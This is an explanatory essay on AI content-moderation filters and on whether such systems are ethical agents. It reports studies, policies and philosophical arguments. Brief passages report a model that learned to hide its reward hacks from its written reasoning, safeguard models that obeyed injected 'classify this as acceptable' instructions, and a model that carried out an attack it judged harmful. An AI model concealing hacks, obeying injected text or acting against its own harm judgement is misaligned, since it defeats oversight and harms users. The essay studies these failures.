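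The gap widened when Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe items. Iris then caught 93.2% of harmful replies and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard caught 31.0%. The researchers scored models that write their verdicts by the probability each gave to the word for "violating" as opposed to "safe". These probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1. If a model gives 0.99 to both clear and doubtful violations, no threshold will separate them, and an operator who wants fewer false positives must also lose many correct flags. Sending only the doubtful cases to a person also becomes hard, unless the policy describes them in words.

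Ovalle and colleagues also tested the models on ten public test sets. They used two language models to check the labels in those sets against the Iris policy, and both models marked the same labels, about 16% of the total, as conflicting with it. Removing those items raised the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's average F1 on requests from 0.69 to 0.86, so many of its apparent mistakes were probably due to differences between the policy it was given and the one the labellers used. The two checking models were also among those being tested, so the filtering may have inflated their scores, but gpt-oss-safeguard wasn't one of them.

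### Bluesky's rules in more or less detail

Majumdar and colleagues studied how much a policy's wording matters on Bluesky, which attaches labels such as "porn", "rude" and "threat" to posts. They collected 4,000 posts with text and pictures, judged them under Bluesky's policy, and gave general-purpose models different amounts of that policy. The shortest version had only the names and definitions of the labels. Longer ones added the reasons for the rules, or detailed criteria and exceptions, or both.

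When given only definitions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed criteria roughly halved the share they flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. The exceptions in those criteria probably explain some of the change, since a definition of nudity doesn't specify which nudity the platform allows. An operator who writes only a one-line policy is therefore likely to get a filter that is too strict.

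The researchers also report that 95–96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when they gave it more or less of the policy. This is compatible with a large change in the number of flags, because most posts are harmless under any version. If a model flags 80 posts in 1,000 under a short policy and only 40 of the same posts under a long one, 96% of its decisions are unchanged even though it flags half as many posts.

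The results for a random sample of 1,000 posts, using the full policy, were as follows.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba, open) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

People judged only 2.7% of these posts to be violations, about 27 in all. Gemini therefore caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts. Bluesky's system caught about three and flagged nothing by mistake. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models are substantially better, which is true by F1, a score that weights precision and recall equally. But a platform that removes posts automatically might prefer to miss violations than have nearly half its removals be mistakes. The recall figures could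 also easily be off by 15 percentage points or more, because they are based on only about 27 violations.

The best models did about as well with past decisions as with written rules. Gemini reached an F1 of 0.59 when given ten typical posts for each label, with ten safe posts for contrast. The researchers compare using rules to civil law, which relies on codes, and using past decisions to common law, which relies on precedent. Using precedents takes much more computation, because the model has to process all the example pictures again for each new post. Choosing the ten past cases most similar to the new post made performance worse, though a human judge would normally find the closest precedents the most useful. With these similar cases, the models flagged too much, especially as "rude".

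### Experts, repeatability and human staff

None of this shows that the models agree with expert moderators. The researchers in the Bluesky study supplied the labels themselves. They agreed with each other well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but they acknowledge that they were not professional moderators. Ovalle and colleagues used a panel of language models to label their training data, and checked those labels against the majority view of three human annotators. The labels matched on 88% of requests and 83% of replies.

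Majumdar and colleagues ran their models at the setting that makes answers as repeatable as possible, so their study doesn't show how often a model would label the same post differently at ordinary settings. It does show that labels can differ between models. Gemma and Qwen usually gave the same label, but Qwen often chose "porn" where Gemma chose "sexual", and "safe" where Gemma chose "rude". A platform that replaced one model with another could therefore end up applying a different standard even if its written policy stayed the same.

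The study's speed and price figures also help show whether such models could take over from staff. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, or roughly 2,600 a minute. Gemma, with the full policy, processed about 49 posts with pictures a minute on the researchers' equipment, so about 53 copies could keep up with the average flow. At the prices the researchers paid, sending every post to Gemini would cost around $46,000 a day. A large company could afford either, though it would save a lot by using a cheap classifier to discard obviously harmless posts first.

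Bluesky has automated its labels for sexual material, graphic material and self-harm, but leaves "rude", "intolerance" and "threat" to human moderators. The study offers some support for that division. When two of the researchers reviewed the posts that one model labeled rude and the other labeled safe, they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. People have no special method for these cases either, but a moderator can ask a colleague. OpenAI's guide likewise presents gpt-oss-safeguard as a way to sort cases and reduce moderators' workload, with some cases still going to them.

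### When the chatbot decides for itself

A chatbot also judges harm when it decides whether to answer a request, usually without an operator's policy for that case. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The same question may come from someone preparing for the Fourth of July or someone building a bomb. OpenAI trained its models to be as helpful as they can while keeping the reply within safety limits, and to rely less on sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Its main models learn the company's policies during training and reason from them when they reply. OpenAI can't revise what these models have learned by editing a paragraph, the way an operator of gpt-oss-safeguard can revise its policy.

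The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgement than on lists. It directs Claude to weigh the possible harm of a reply against its benefits, such as education, creative work and people's freedom to run their own lives. The factors include how likely, severe and widespread the harm would be, whether the person at risk has consented, and whether the information is easily available anyway. Claude is also supposed to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for all of them.

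Suppose 1,000 people ask Claude the same question. The answer gives 999 of them a benefit worth 1 unit each, and the other person intends harm. If the answer raises that person's chance of success by 10 percentage points and success would do 100 units of damage, the expected harm is 10 and the benefit is 999, so Claude should answer. If success would do 10 million units of damage, the expected harm is a million, and Claude should refuse, although the proportion of bad users is the same. Anthropic doesn't ask Claude to do this calculation, and nobody could supply the numbers for most requests. But the constitution asks the model to do, in each conversation, much of the weighing that an ordinary filter's operator does when choosing a threshold. It forbids a few things outright, including sexual material involving children.

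OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is more like a code in how it treats sexual content. The versions published in 2025 forbid sexual content involving minors in every context. They also prohibit erotica and depictions of non-consensual sex by default, with exceptions for scientific, historical, news, creative and other contexts. These exceptions closely resemble the "serious value" part of the *Miller* test, though no local community's standards apply. Because nearly all erotica is creative writing of some kind, the model has to make a difficult judgment about whether a story is just an excuse for its sex scene, a question courts have long argued about.

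The next section discusses whether this kind of weighing amounts to ethical reasoning. That depends partly on whether the reasons a model writes down are the ones that determined its answer.

### Did the stated reasons produce the verdict?

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented material, such as language that doesn't reflect the operator's policy. For example, a model given a forum policy that tolerates swearing might reason from a stricter rule that isn't in the policy. An operator can catch this error by reading the reasoning, but reasoning that looks correct and leaves out what mattered is a harder problem.

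Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that get a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

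If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often. It was a small run, separate from any released model, and the tasks weren't moderation, but the lesson still applies to it. If a company penalises its filter whenever the reasoning mentions a user's religion, the filter may learn to ignore religion, or it may keep using religion in its decisions without mentioning it.

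OpenAI says it put no direct pressure of this kind on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning. However, its guide recommends asking for a short rationale in the output, separate from the reasoning. The model is supposed to "decide, then justify briefly", and in the guide's sample output the verdict comes first and the rationale last. If a platform passes only the rationale on to a user whose post it has removed, the user gets an explanation written after the decision. People often explain themselves this way too, and the explanation may be accurate, but it isn't accurate merely because it accompanies the verdict.

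The Bluesky study comes close to testing the question in content moderation. Majumdar and colleagues asked the models to justify their labels and cite the policy passages that supported them. Gemma and Qwen cited much the same rules when they chose the same label, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but the correlation fell to 0.58 when they chose different labels. One post contained a crude sexual insult to Christ. Gemma labelled it "intolerance" and focused on the attack on Christians, while Qwen labelled it "rude" and focused on the language.

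So the reasons and the verdicts go together, as we would expect if the reasons produced the verdicts, or if each model picked a label first and then found a rule to match. The stronger evidence is that the models flagged fewer posts when the researchers gave them more of the policy. The policy's text must therefore have influenced some verdicts, though this doesn't tell us whether the rule a model cited for a particular post affected that verdict.

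An operator could test whether the model's decisions depend on the reasons it gives by taking 100 posts that it allowed under the policy's medical exception, deleting the exception, and running the posts again. If the model now marks 95 of them as violations, those decisions depended on the exception. If it still allows 40, it would have allowed those without the exception. A person would have to read the 40, because there might be a second good reason to allow some of them.

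The opposite test changes something the policy treats as irrelevant. The operator could rewrite posts in African American English without changing their meaning, as in the pair of sentences that Perspective scored so differently. If the verdicts change but dialect never appears in the written reasons, those reasons omit a cause of the verdicts.

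## Which of these systems are ethical agents?

All six systems are ethical-impact agents in Moor's scheme, because each affects what people can read, post or borrow. Nobody has shown that any of them has the consciousness and free will of a full ethical agent. The remaining question is whether each is an implicit agent, whose designers have done the ethical thinking, or an explicit agent, which works out for itself what should be done.

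| System | What it works on | When principles conflict | Justification it gives | Who can change the standard | Kind of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library filter | Web addresses in categories | Exceptions fixed in advance, such as "Medical" | Name of a category | The vendor, with local additions and deletions | Implicit |
| Perspective | Text, scored to match annotators' labels | Nothing | A number | Jigsaw by retraining, websites by threshold | Implicit |
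| Instagram's nudity classifier | Pixels and, by Meta's account, text in pictures | At most, one feature offsets another in a total | None | Meta | Implicit |
| Delphi | Patterns learned from people's verdicts | Often a sensible answer, with no principle stated | A short phrase | Its developers, with new labels | Implicit, near the border |
| ChatGPT in Mason City | A title, and whatever it had learned about the book | Legislators had already settled the matter | "Yes, but" and a comment | Legislators, and administrators by their question | Ethical-impact only |
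| Policy-reading model | A written policy and a post | Follows the policy's order of precedence, or interprets | Written reasons | Whoever writes the policy | Depends on the policy |

These labels apply to a system doing a particular job, so a capable program can rank below a crude one as an ethical agent. A library filter is an implicit agent because its vendor built a concern for children into the list. In Mason City, ChatGPT only had to report whether a book described a sex act, and nothing in its design concerned what belongs in a school library. Its comments on a scene's literary value came closest to ethics, but Exman had to ignore them. If she had asked whether *Beloved* suited a 14-year-old, the same program would have had to weigh competing considerations.

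The weights in Instagram's classifier reflect only how well each feature predicted reviewers' decisions. In the simplified version described earlier, the words "breast cancer" partly offset a visible nipple, which resembles how a person might balance modesty against health. But if pornographers start to misuse the words, retraining makes them count for less, even though information about cancer is as valuable as before.

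Delphi is harder to classify. It condemned killing a bear but allowed killing one to save a child, as if it ranked a child's life above an animal's. On Moor's looser wording, acting as if it had principles would be enough to make it an explicit ethical agent. But Delphi's principles, if it had any, changed with the wording of the question. A principle about noise doesn't begin to apply at 12:30, and a principle against killing doesn't lapse when genocide creates jobs. "Implicit" therefore seems the better label.

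Delphi-Hybrid is an explicit ethical agent by the check that Tolmeijer and colleagues proposed, because its developers wrote Gert's moral rules into the program. It is not a very good one, since Delphi's learned labels could override the rules, but the category depends on how a machine reaches a verdict, not on whether the verdict is sound.

### The ability to break a norm

*On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) offers a sharper test, under which a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it lacks the ability to violate it. If a toaster that gives clever advice about diet electrocutes someone, it has malfunctioned rather than attempted murder. An explicit agent can evaluate its options and may even break a rule to serve the rule's purpose, as a self-driving car might break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident.

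Library filters fit the implicit category because they could not violate their lists, even though they violated sensible norms all the time. When Websense blocked the cancer treatment centre in Louisiana, it did what its list required and had no way to detect that the entry was absurd. A librarian with the same instructions could have noticed this and disobeyed.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think that regulators, at least, have no hope of finding the difference inside the machine, because modern systems are too opaque. They propose two conditions that an outside observer can check. First, some theory of which actions are ethical must predict the machine's behaviour better than any known alternative, though not necessarily perfectly. Second, no one can guarantee that the machine will always choose the actions that are ethical under that theory.

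A library filter fails the first condition, because its blocklist predicts its behaviour better than any theory about harm to children does. Perspective probably fails too. Its scores were best predicted by how annotators tended to rate similar words, which is why it penalised harmless sentences about Black women. A policy-reading model does better. Its verdicts can be predicted fairly well by assuming that it removes what a sensible reading of the policy forbids, and OpenAI's own tests show that nobody can guarantee those verdicts. However, "ethical" in this scheme means only a concrete set of expectations, so a policy against cheating in a computer game might qualify as well as one against cruelty.

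The paper also gives a formal definition. Let *A* be the set of actions open to the machine, *P* the actions that our expectations permit, *M* the actions that the machine treats as permitted, and *C* the actions that would show a defect because the maker promised they wouldn't happen. No permitted action can be a defect. For an implicit agent, everything outside *M* is a defect, everything in *M* is also in *P*, and the actions in *M* are all ethically equivalent. An explicit agent must satisfy three clauses:

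- If it permits an action, it permits every action that our expectations count as equivalent.
- Any action that it regards as equivalent to one in *P* is itself in *P*.
- At least one action is wrong without being a defect, so (*A* \ *P*) \ *C* is not empty.

No machine can be both kinds in the same situation. Every action outside *M* is a defect, so an action that is wrong without being a defect would have to be in *M*. But an implicit agent's *M* contains only permitted actions, so it can't include a wrong one.

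The formal definition is too broad. It counts a filter that tosses a coin for each post as an explicit ethical agent, provided its maker promises nothing more. Nobody can extract any ethical categories from this filter, and for such machines Dyrkolbotn and colleagues stipulate that *M* is empty and that the machine classes actions as equivalent exactly when we do. The first two clauses then hold automatically. The third also holds, because a wrongful removal by a working coin-tosser is not a defect. The researchers call their classification preliminary. Their informal conditions are better to use because they exclude this case, since no ethical theory predicts a coin toss.

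Even there, unpredictability is doubtful evidence of autonomy. A language model normally generates text by drawing each word at random from a set of probabilities, and Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this variation is neither choice nor authorship. An operator can turn off most of it, as Majumdar and colleagues did when they set their models to give the most repeatable answers. It would be odd if that setting could turn an explicit agent into an implicit one. The ability that matters is recognizing when a rule has given the wrong result, as the librarian does, and a machine might have that ability even if it gave the same answer every time.

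### Following someone else's policy

Suppose an operator gives a policy-reading model a rule that forbids posts mocking disabled people, then replaces it with one that forbids posts defending them. A model that worked exactly as OpenAI intends would enforce both rules with equal care, and its written reasoning would look equally orderly. This suggests that the model reasons about a text and that the ethics, good or bad, are the operator's.

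People also apply rules written by others, as when a customs officer seizes novels under a law he thinks foolish. But the officer has a view of the law, can tell his superiors about it, and might at some point refuse to go on. A model might also balk at a cruel rule, because its developers trained it on other material that condemns cruelty. The operator would regard that as a fault, since the product is supposed to follow the policy, but for someone looking for an ethical agent it would be the most interesting thing the model did. A filter that always obeys its policy is an excellent tool, but it is a poor candidate for explicit ethical agency.

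*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "LLM pluralism" to mean that a language model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable one of its own. The survey lists this among the difficulties in crediting models with moral competence, which it separates from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. The same pluralism makes these models useful as filters, because one model can serve both a strict school and a permissive art forum.

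The wording of the policy also matters. If the policy is "Remove photographs that show an uncovered female nipple", the model has little left to decide once it has recognised the picture. A policy such as "Remove posts that are likely to injure someone's interests" leaves nearly all of the decision to the model, which has to work out who might be hurt, how badly and how probably, and whether the post does enough good to outweigh that harm. The operator chose the test, but its wording doesn't settle which posts should be removed. Judges are in a similar position when a statute forbids the "undue" exploitation of sex, and applying such a statute takes more than interpreting a word.

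It seems best to classify a policy-reading model by the policy it has been given. A model given closed rules is an implicit agent, though a more flexible one than a library filter. A model given open ethical terms, or conflicting rules with no stated order of precedence, does what Moor expected of an explicit agent. The strongest candidate is a chatbot that decides for itself whether to answer a request, because it may have to weigh harms against benefits in cases that no rule covers, as Claude is meant to do under Anthropic's constitution. This classification relies on Moor's weaker wording, that an explicit agent need only act as if it had principles. On the stronger wording, it would depend on whether the model's stated reasons produce its verdicts, which remains uncertain.

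Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would add that a machine can't be shown to be an ethical agent by its giving good reasons for its actions. Several ethical theories can recommend the same actions for different reasons, so a machine that is good at rationalising could justify everything it did with a theory that played no part in its behaviour.

### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the bar much lower. They defend a "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility. Whether something is an agent depends, for them, on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer has chosen to record. At a given level, an agent must meet three criteria:

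- Interactivity: it responds to its surroundings by changing state.
- Autonomy: it can also change state without such a prompt.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if it can cause good or evil. Suppose one hospital carer kills a patient and another cures one, and both meet the criteria for agency on everything an observer has recorded. If the observer can't tell which carer is a person and which is a program, Floridi and Sanders see no reason to call only one of them a moral agent.

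Their best illustration is Menace, a matchbox machine that Donald Michie built in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. It had about 300 boxes, one for each position, and the coloured beads in each box stood for possible moves. The operator chose a move by drawing a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removed one bead for each move Menace had made, and after a win added extra ones, until losing moves became impossible. Someone watching a single game sees a player whose rules don't change. Someone watching a long tournament sees it learn, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who can open the boxes and read the instructions sees one fixed procedure for moving beads, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

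A library filter with a fixed list is interactive because it responds to each request with a page or a refusal. But it does nothing between requests and never changes its rules, so it fails the other two criteria. An email filter that learns from its user can meet all three. When the user moves messages to the junk folder, the program recalculates its weights overnight and treats similar messages differently the next day. It is therefore an agent for a user who sees only the mail, but for a programmer who can read the code, it follows a fixed procedure, like Menace.

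An observer's ignorance can make almost anything count as an agent. After Edelman published his list of wrongly blocked sites, Cyber Patrol unblocked most of those it had blocked. A librarian who couldn't see the list would have seen what looked like a filter changing its own rules in response to criticism, when an employee had presumably read the list and edited a file. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels of abstraction suit a purpose better than others, and the level that includes the employee is surely better for finding out who wrongly blocked an orphanage. But then whether the filter counts as an agent depends mostly on the choice of level, and rather little on the three criteria.

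These criteria also measure learning more than ethics. A spam filter that adjusts its weights meets them easily. A policy-reading model with fixed weights has trouble meeting the adaptability criterion, although it can consider a woman's reasons for posting a photograph of her scar. A chatbot may seem to adapt when its user corrects it during a conversation, but if the whole conversation is counted as input, the chatbot is applying the same fixed weights to a longer text.

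### The email filter and its threshold

Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on observable behaviour. An agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold, and evil if any action crosses it. Their earlier piece, *Webbot* (1999), calls an email filter "faulty (evil)" if it stops messages it should let through or lets through messages it should stop. The number of these mistakes measures the evil. A perfect filter makes none, but for a filter that keeps learning, a more realistic threshold would be a maximum percentage of mistakes.

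A count treats all mistakes as equal. The filter in the first section's table mishandled about 1% of posts, so it would be morally good with a tolerance of 2%, and a program that never flagged anything would score even better. *Webbot* also offers a finer comparison, under which one state of affairs is worse than another only if it contains all the other's mistakes and at least one more. That avoids treating a lost hospital letter as equal to an unwanted advertisement. But it can't rank two filters that make different mistakes, which is the usual choice an operator faces.

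In either case, someone other than the filter has already decided what should pass. This is reasonable for email, because the user knows which messages are welcome. For obscenity, the whole dispute is about what should pass, and the method assumes it has been settled. People also set the tolerance by ethical judgement, as Floridi and Sanders accept. The threshold is useful for checking whether a filter behaves acceptably by a given standard, but it gives no reason to attribute that standard to the filter.

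The approach does offer a way to talk about bad behaviour when no person is to blame. Floridi and Sanders separate accountability, which means being the source of good or evil, from responsibility, which means deserving praise or blame. A search dog that finds a buried child is the source of something good, though it thinks it is playing a game. Oedipus was the source of his father's death, though he had done his best to avoid it. In the same way, they would hold a program accountable without blaming it, and people would respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Large teams build software from parts written by other teams, so this can be more practical than looking for one programmer to blame.

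### Designers, moral entities and moral factors

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, accept the levels of abstraction but use them to argue against the conclusion. They distinguish the user's view from the designer's, and imagine that a table controls the program and is unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. If the program can't modify its table, it is plainly different from a person from the designer's view. It is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. They argue that even if the program could rewrite the whole table, and had learning and intentions of a sort, the designer would keep a strong share of the responsibility.

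A library filter has an unmodifiable table, since only the vendor or a librarian can edit the list. So does Instagram's classifier between rounds of training, although its table consists of learned weights. Blocker Plus, a fictional filter invented by the ACM, has a modifiable table because it retrains itself on user reports. The activists who corrupted it deserve blame, but the company let their reports change the weights. When a filter learns from its users, more people influence its verdicts, but the designer is still one of them.

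Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006) that computer systems are not moral agents because they lack mental states and, even if they had them, would lack the intention to act that comes from an agent's freedom. But she doesn't consider them morally neutral like rocks, because people make them for a purpose, and their design carries that purpose into what users do. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the system and the user all contribute, and all three can be morally evaluated.

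In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) describes a moral agent as one that can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, is expected by others to behave morally, and is responsible for what it does. He calls any person or thing that helps to determine a moral outcome a "moral factor", so a filter can be a moral factor without being a moral agent. A speed bump and a pothole both slow cars down, but only the speed bump is an *intentional* factor, because somebody put it there for that purpose.

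That distinction separates two kinds of wrongful block that look identical to a library user. A filter that blocked a fly-fishing outfitter as pornography was an accidental factor in keeping information from people, while CYBERSitter was an intentional factor when it blocked gay sites and its maker defended the policy. Brey would also look beyond the filter to the network around it, which in the Brazilian case included the classifier, the rule about female nipples, the lack of a guaranteed human review and a notice that cited the wrong guidelines. Asking whether the classifier was an agent would not have fixed any of these.

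Brey accepts that a program could be a "quasi-moral agent" if it can deliberate about morality, explain its decisions and take feedback. It would still lack responsibility, because it has no free will and feels neither praise nor blame. This description was mostly a forecast in 2014, but it now fits chatbots fairly well.

He also observed that people can argue with a person but can only alter a speed bump physically. This contrast applies less well to current software, because an operator can change a policy-reading model's verdicts by writing to it. But in OpenAI's tests, its safeguard models sometimes broke a prohibition because of instructions in the user's message. A moderator who reads "classify this as acceptable" at the end of a post recognises a trick. The instruction gives no reason, so following it doesn't show that a model can respond to argument.

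### Feeling and understanding

Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms can't be moral agents because they are not sentient. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. Véliz argues that one has to have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone, and that for a program that feels nothing, values can only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their importance. Delphi-Hybrid fits this description well, since it gives one kind of label a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1.

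The few people born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that it is wrong to burn somebody, which shows that a moral agent needn't have felt the particular harm it judges. But these people feel grief, fear and disappointment, so the example leaves open whether a being with no feelings at all could understand harm.

Sentience may be necessary for finding something obscene in the everyday sense, but not for deciding an obscenity case correctly. On Feinberg's account, someone who calls a picture obscene normally implies that it offends them, and a program without feelings couldn't truthfully imply that. The legal tests, however, could be applied correctly by someone who is no longer shocked by anything. An American juror has to apply the community's standard, whatever the juror's own taste, and a Canadian judge has to estimate a risk of harm.

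Robert Sparrow argues in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021) that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of what someone says about it depends partly on the life they have led. Advice about a dying parent means more from a friend who has been through it. A machine has led no life, so he concludes that it could offer only a shallow imitation of ethics. This seems right about much moral advice, and it counts against consulting Delphi about a family quarrel. It matters less for content moderation, where users want the same rule for everyone and would be alarmed if a moderator's life history decided which posts stayed up.

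Moor answered demands of this kind by comparing ethics to chess. A chess program represents the position and the legal moves and calculates a good one, and few people think it must enjoy chess before it can play. Perhaps a machine could "do" ethics in the same way. But chess has a clear standard of success, which is winning the game. Moor himself says ethical standards are fuzzier, so we have to rely more on a machine's justifications to judge its decisions.

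In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim base agency on justification. They start from the idea that an action can be explained both by its causes and by the reasons for it. Neurons cause a person's arm to move, for example, but her reason for raising it is that she wants to vote. On this view, a machine is an agent if reasons can coherently explain its behaviour, whatever it is made of and whether or not it feels anything. Delphi's changed answer about drums at 12:30 fails this test because it has a cause but no reason. A model does much better if it allows a mastectomy photograph under a medical exception and forbids it when the operator deletes the exception.

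Keshet rejects this line of reply. He argues that responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments and owns them, and that a language model's apparent meanings derive from the people who wrote its training data. Its outputs may be coherent and open to moral evaluation, but in his view reasons don't guide them, because a mapping from inputs to probabilities fully describes how the model works. That inference is weak, since a complete description of a judge's neurons wouldn't show that she had ignored the evidence. His point about commitment is harder to answer. A moderator who allows one medical photograph on Monday feels some pressure to allow a similar one on Tuesday, or to explain the difference. A filter that processes each post separately doesn't take its earlier decisions into account.

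*Black Box Deployed* (2025) sets aside whether language models have minds and proposes to judge them by whether their observable behaviour reliably approximates human moral action. It observes that older criteria for artificial moral agents assumed transparent programs that followed rules, which language models are not. It also reports that GPT-4o could already handle its test scenarios impressively. The proposed standard makes sense for deciding whether a model is safe to use, but as a test of agency it has the same problem as Delphi's scores, since a model can approximate human behaviour by reproducing human prejudice.

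*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that the usual test, in which a model chooses an action in a given scenario, is inadequate because a correct choice is not enough to show that the model can reason. Its benchmark therefore tests moral reasoning directly, with the model acting as an assistant that helps people think. This is closer to what Moor wanted from an explicit agent. The role is also more modest, because the person who asked still makes the decision.

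### Judging and acting

A machine that reasons well about harm may still do harm. The UK AI Security Institute found an example in October 2026. In the technical report accompanying the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe a model that often carried out an attack in a test, although it said when asked separately that the attack would harm real people.

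An ordinary filter can't classify a post as harmful and then leave it up, because separate code removes every post that scores above the threshold. A chatbot's judgement that a reply would be harmful and its decision to write that reply are two different outputs, so they can conflict. A developer could test for this by sending a chatbot 200 requests and asking it, in separate conversations, whether answering each would do harm. If it called 50 of the answers harmful and gave 10 of them anyway, it would have acted against its own judgement in a fifth of those cases.

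People also do things they believe to be wrong, and we still consider them agents. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues suggest that a machine that sorts actions correctly and then ignores the result could be the basis for a concept of machine negligence. A gap between a chatbot's moral judgments and its behavior therefore doesn't prove that it lacks ethical agency. But because of that gap, a high score on questions about right and wrong, like those Delphi answered, is poor evidence of how a model will behave when it has to act.

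## When may people hand harm judgements to machines?

Even if a filter's judgements were always sound, it might still be wrong to let it make them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers the work of judges or psychiatrists. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and might even get some right. But in a passage that Moor quotes, he wrote that they would always decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we can't tell a computer.

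Weizenbaum regarded computers as outsiders to human life, whose "bases" for decisions could never suit the situation. Moor replied in 1979 that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer that never gets infections may be very good at choosing drugs to treat them. Weizenbaum also left it unclear whether "bases" meant a computer's internal workings or the justifications it could offer. If he meant justifications, nobody can know in advance that they will all be bad, because a computer might one day support its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice.

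Moor was equally critical of people who trust computers too readily. He thought a computer's judgement should carry no weight until somebody has rigorously tested the computer. Since a computer may be able to make a decision without being entitled to make it, he wanted people to keep asking two questions. What is the computer's competence, and how has anyone demonstrated it? And given our basic goals and values, why is it better to use a computer here than a person?

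He imagined a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only listed the 20% of employees with the least seniority. The headlines about ChatGPT banning books in Iowa made a similar mistake. The district had checked ChatGPT's competence only by reviewing its "yes" answers.

Human-like behaviour in a model is weaker evidence of competence than it may seem. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,854 American adults saw 15 pairs of posts each and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate a policy like X's. Six reasoning models did the same task. The time people took and the amount of text the models generated varied similarly with difficulty. That could help a platform pick out hard cases for review, but a person and a model can both spend longer on a hard case and still get it wrong.

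### Three maxims and one prohibition

To answer the question of when a computer *should* decide, Moor considered three plausible rules and rejected them all.

- Computers should never make decisions that people want to make. A computer that chose which shoe you put on first would make your life worse, however well it chose. But if a computer's medical decisions saved many more lives than people's, the lives would matter more than the pleasure of deciding.
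- Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Some work is so boring or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a loss of accuracy. Moor mentioned factory work and long space flights, but reviewing videos of murder is probably a better example.
- Computers should never make decisions that people can't override. Suppose computers drove much more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever a passenger took control. There would then be a persuasive case for locking the controls.

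All three counterexamples depend on consequences, so they will not convince someone who thinks an accused person has a right to a human judge, even a slightly worse one. But they do show that a general ban on machine decisions would make some people worse off.

Moor kept one prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. His examples of basic values were promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and seeking truth. We judge other decisions by these values and have nothing more basic by which to judge the values themselves, so a computer that changed them might put its own welfare above ours and leave us no agreed standard for objecting. He thought the prohibition would rule out very little, because people rarely change their basic values.

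### Does a threshold set a value?

Choosing a filter's threshold looks like a technical matter, but it involves the priorities that Moor reserved for people. Suppose a filter's score *p* is the true probability that a post breaks the rules. Let *w* be the harm of removing an acceptable post and *v* the harm of leaving a violating one up. Removing the post has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*w*, and leaving it up has an expected harm of *pv*. Removal is therefore the better choice when

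*p* > *w* / (*w* + *v*)

A threshold of 0.8, the default in the Coral Project's commenting software, would make sense if a wrongful removal were four times as bad as a missed violation. If a missed violation were nine times as bad, as it might be for credible threats, the threshold should be 0.1. (Perspective's scores were not true probabilities, so its customers could not have used the formula directly.)

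A computer can do this division without setting any values. But the ratio of *w* to *v* sets the priority between free expression and protection from harm, so on Moor's rule a person must supply it. Suppose an operator tells a program to find the threshold that keeps the most users on the site. People chose this goal, but nobody decided how many wrongful removals are acceptable for each threat caught, so the program in effect sets that priority as a by-product.

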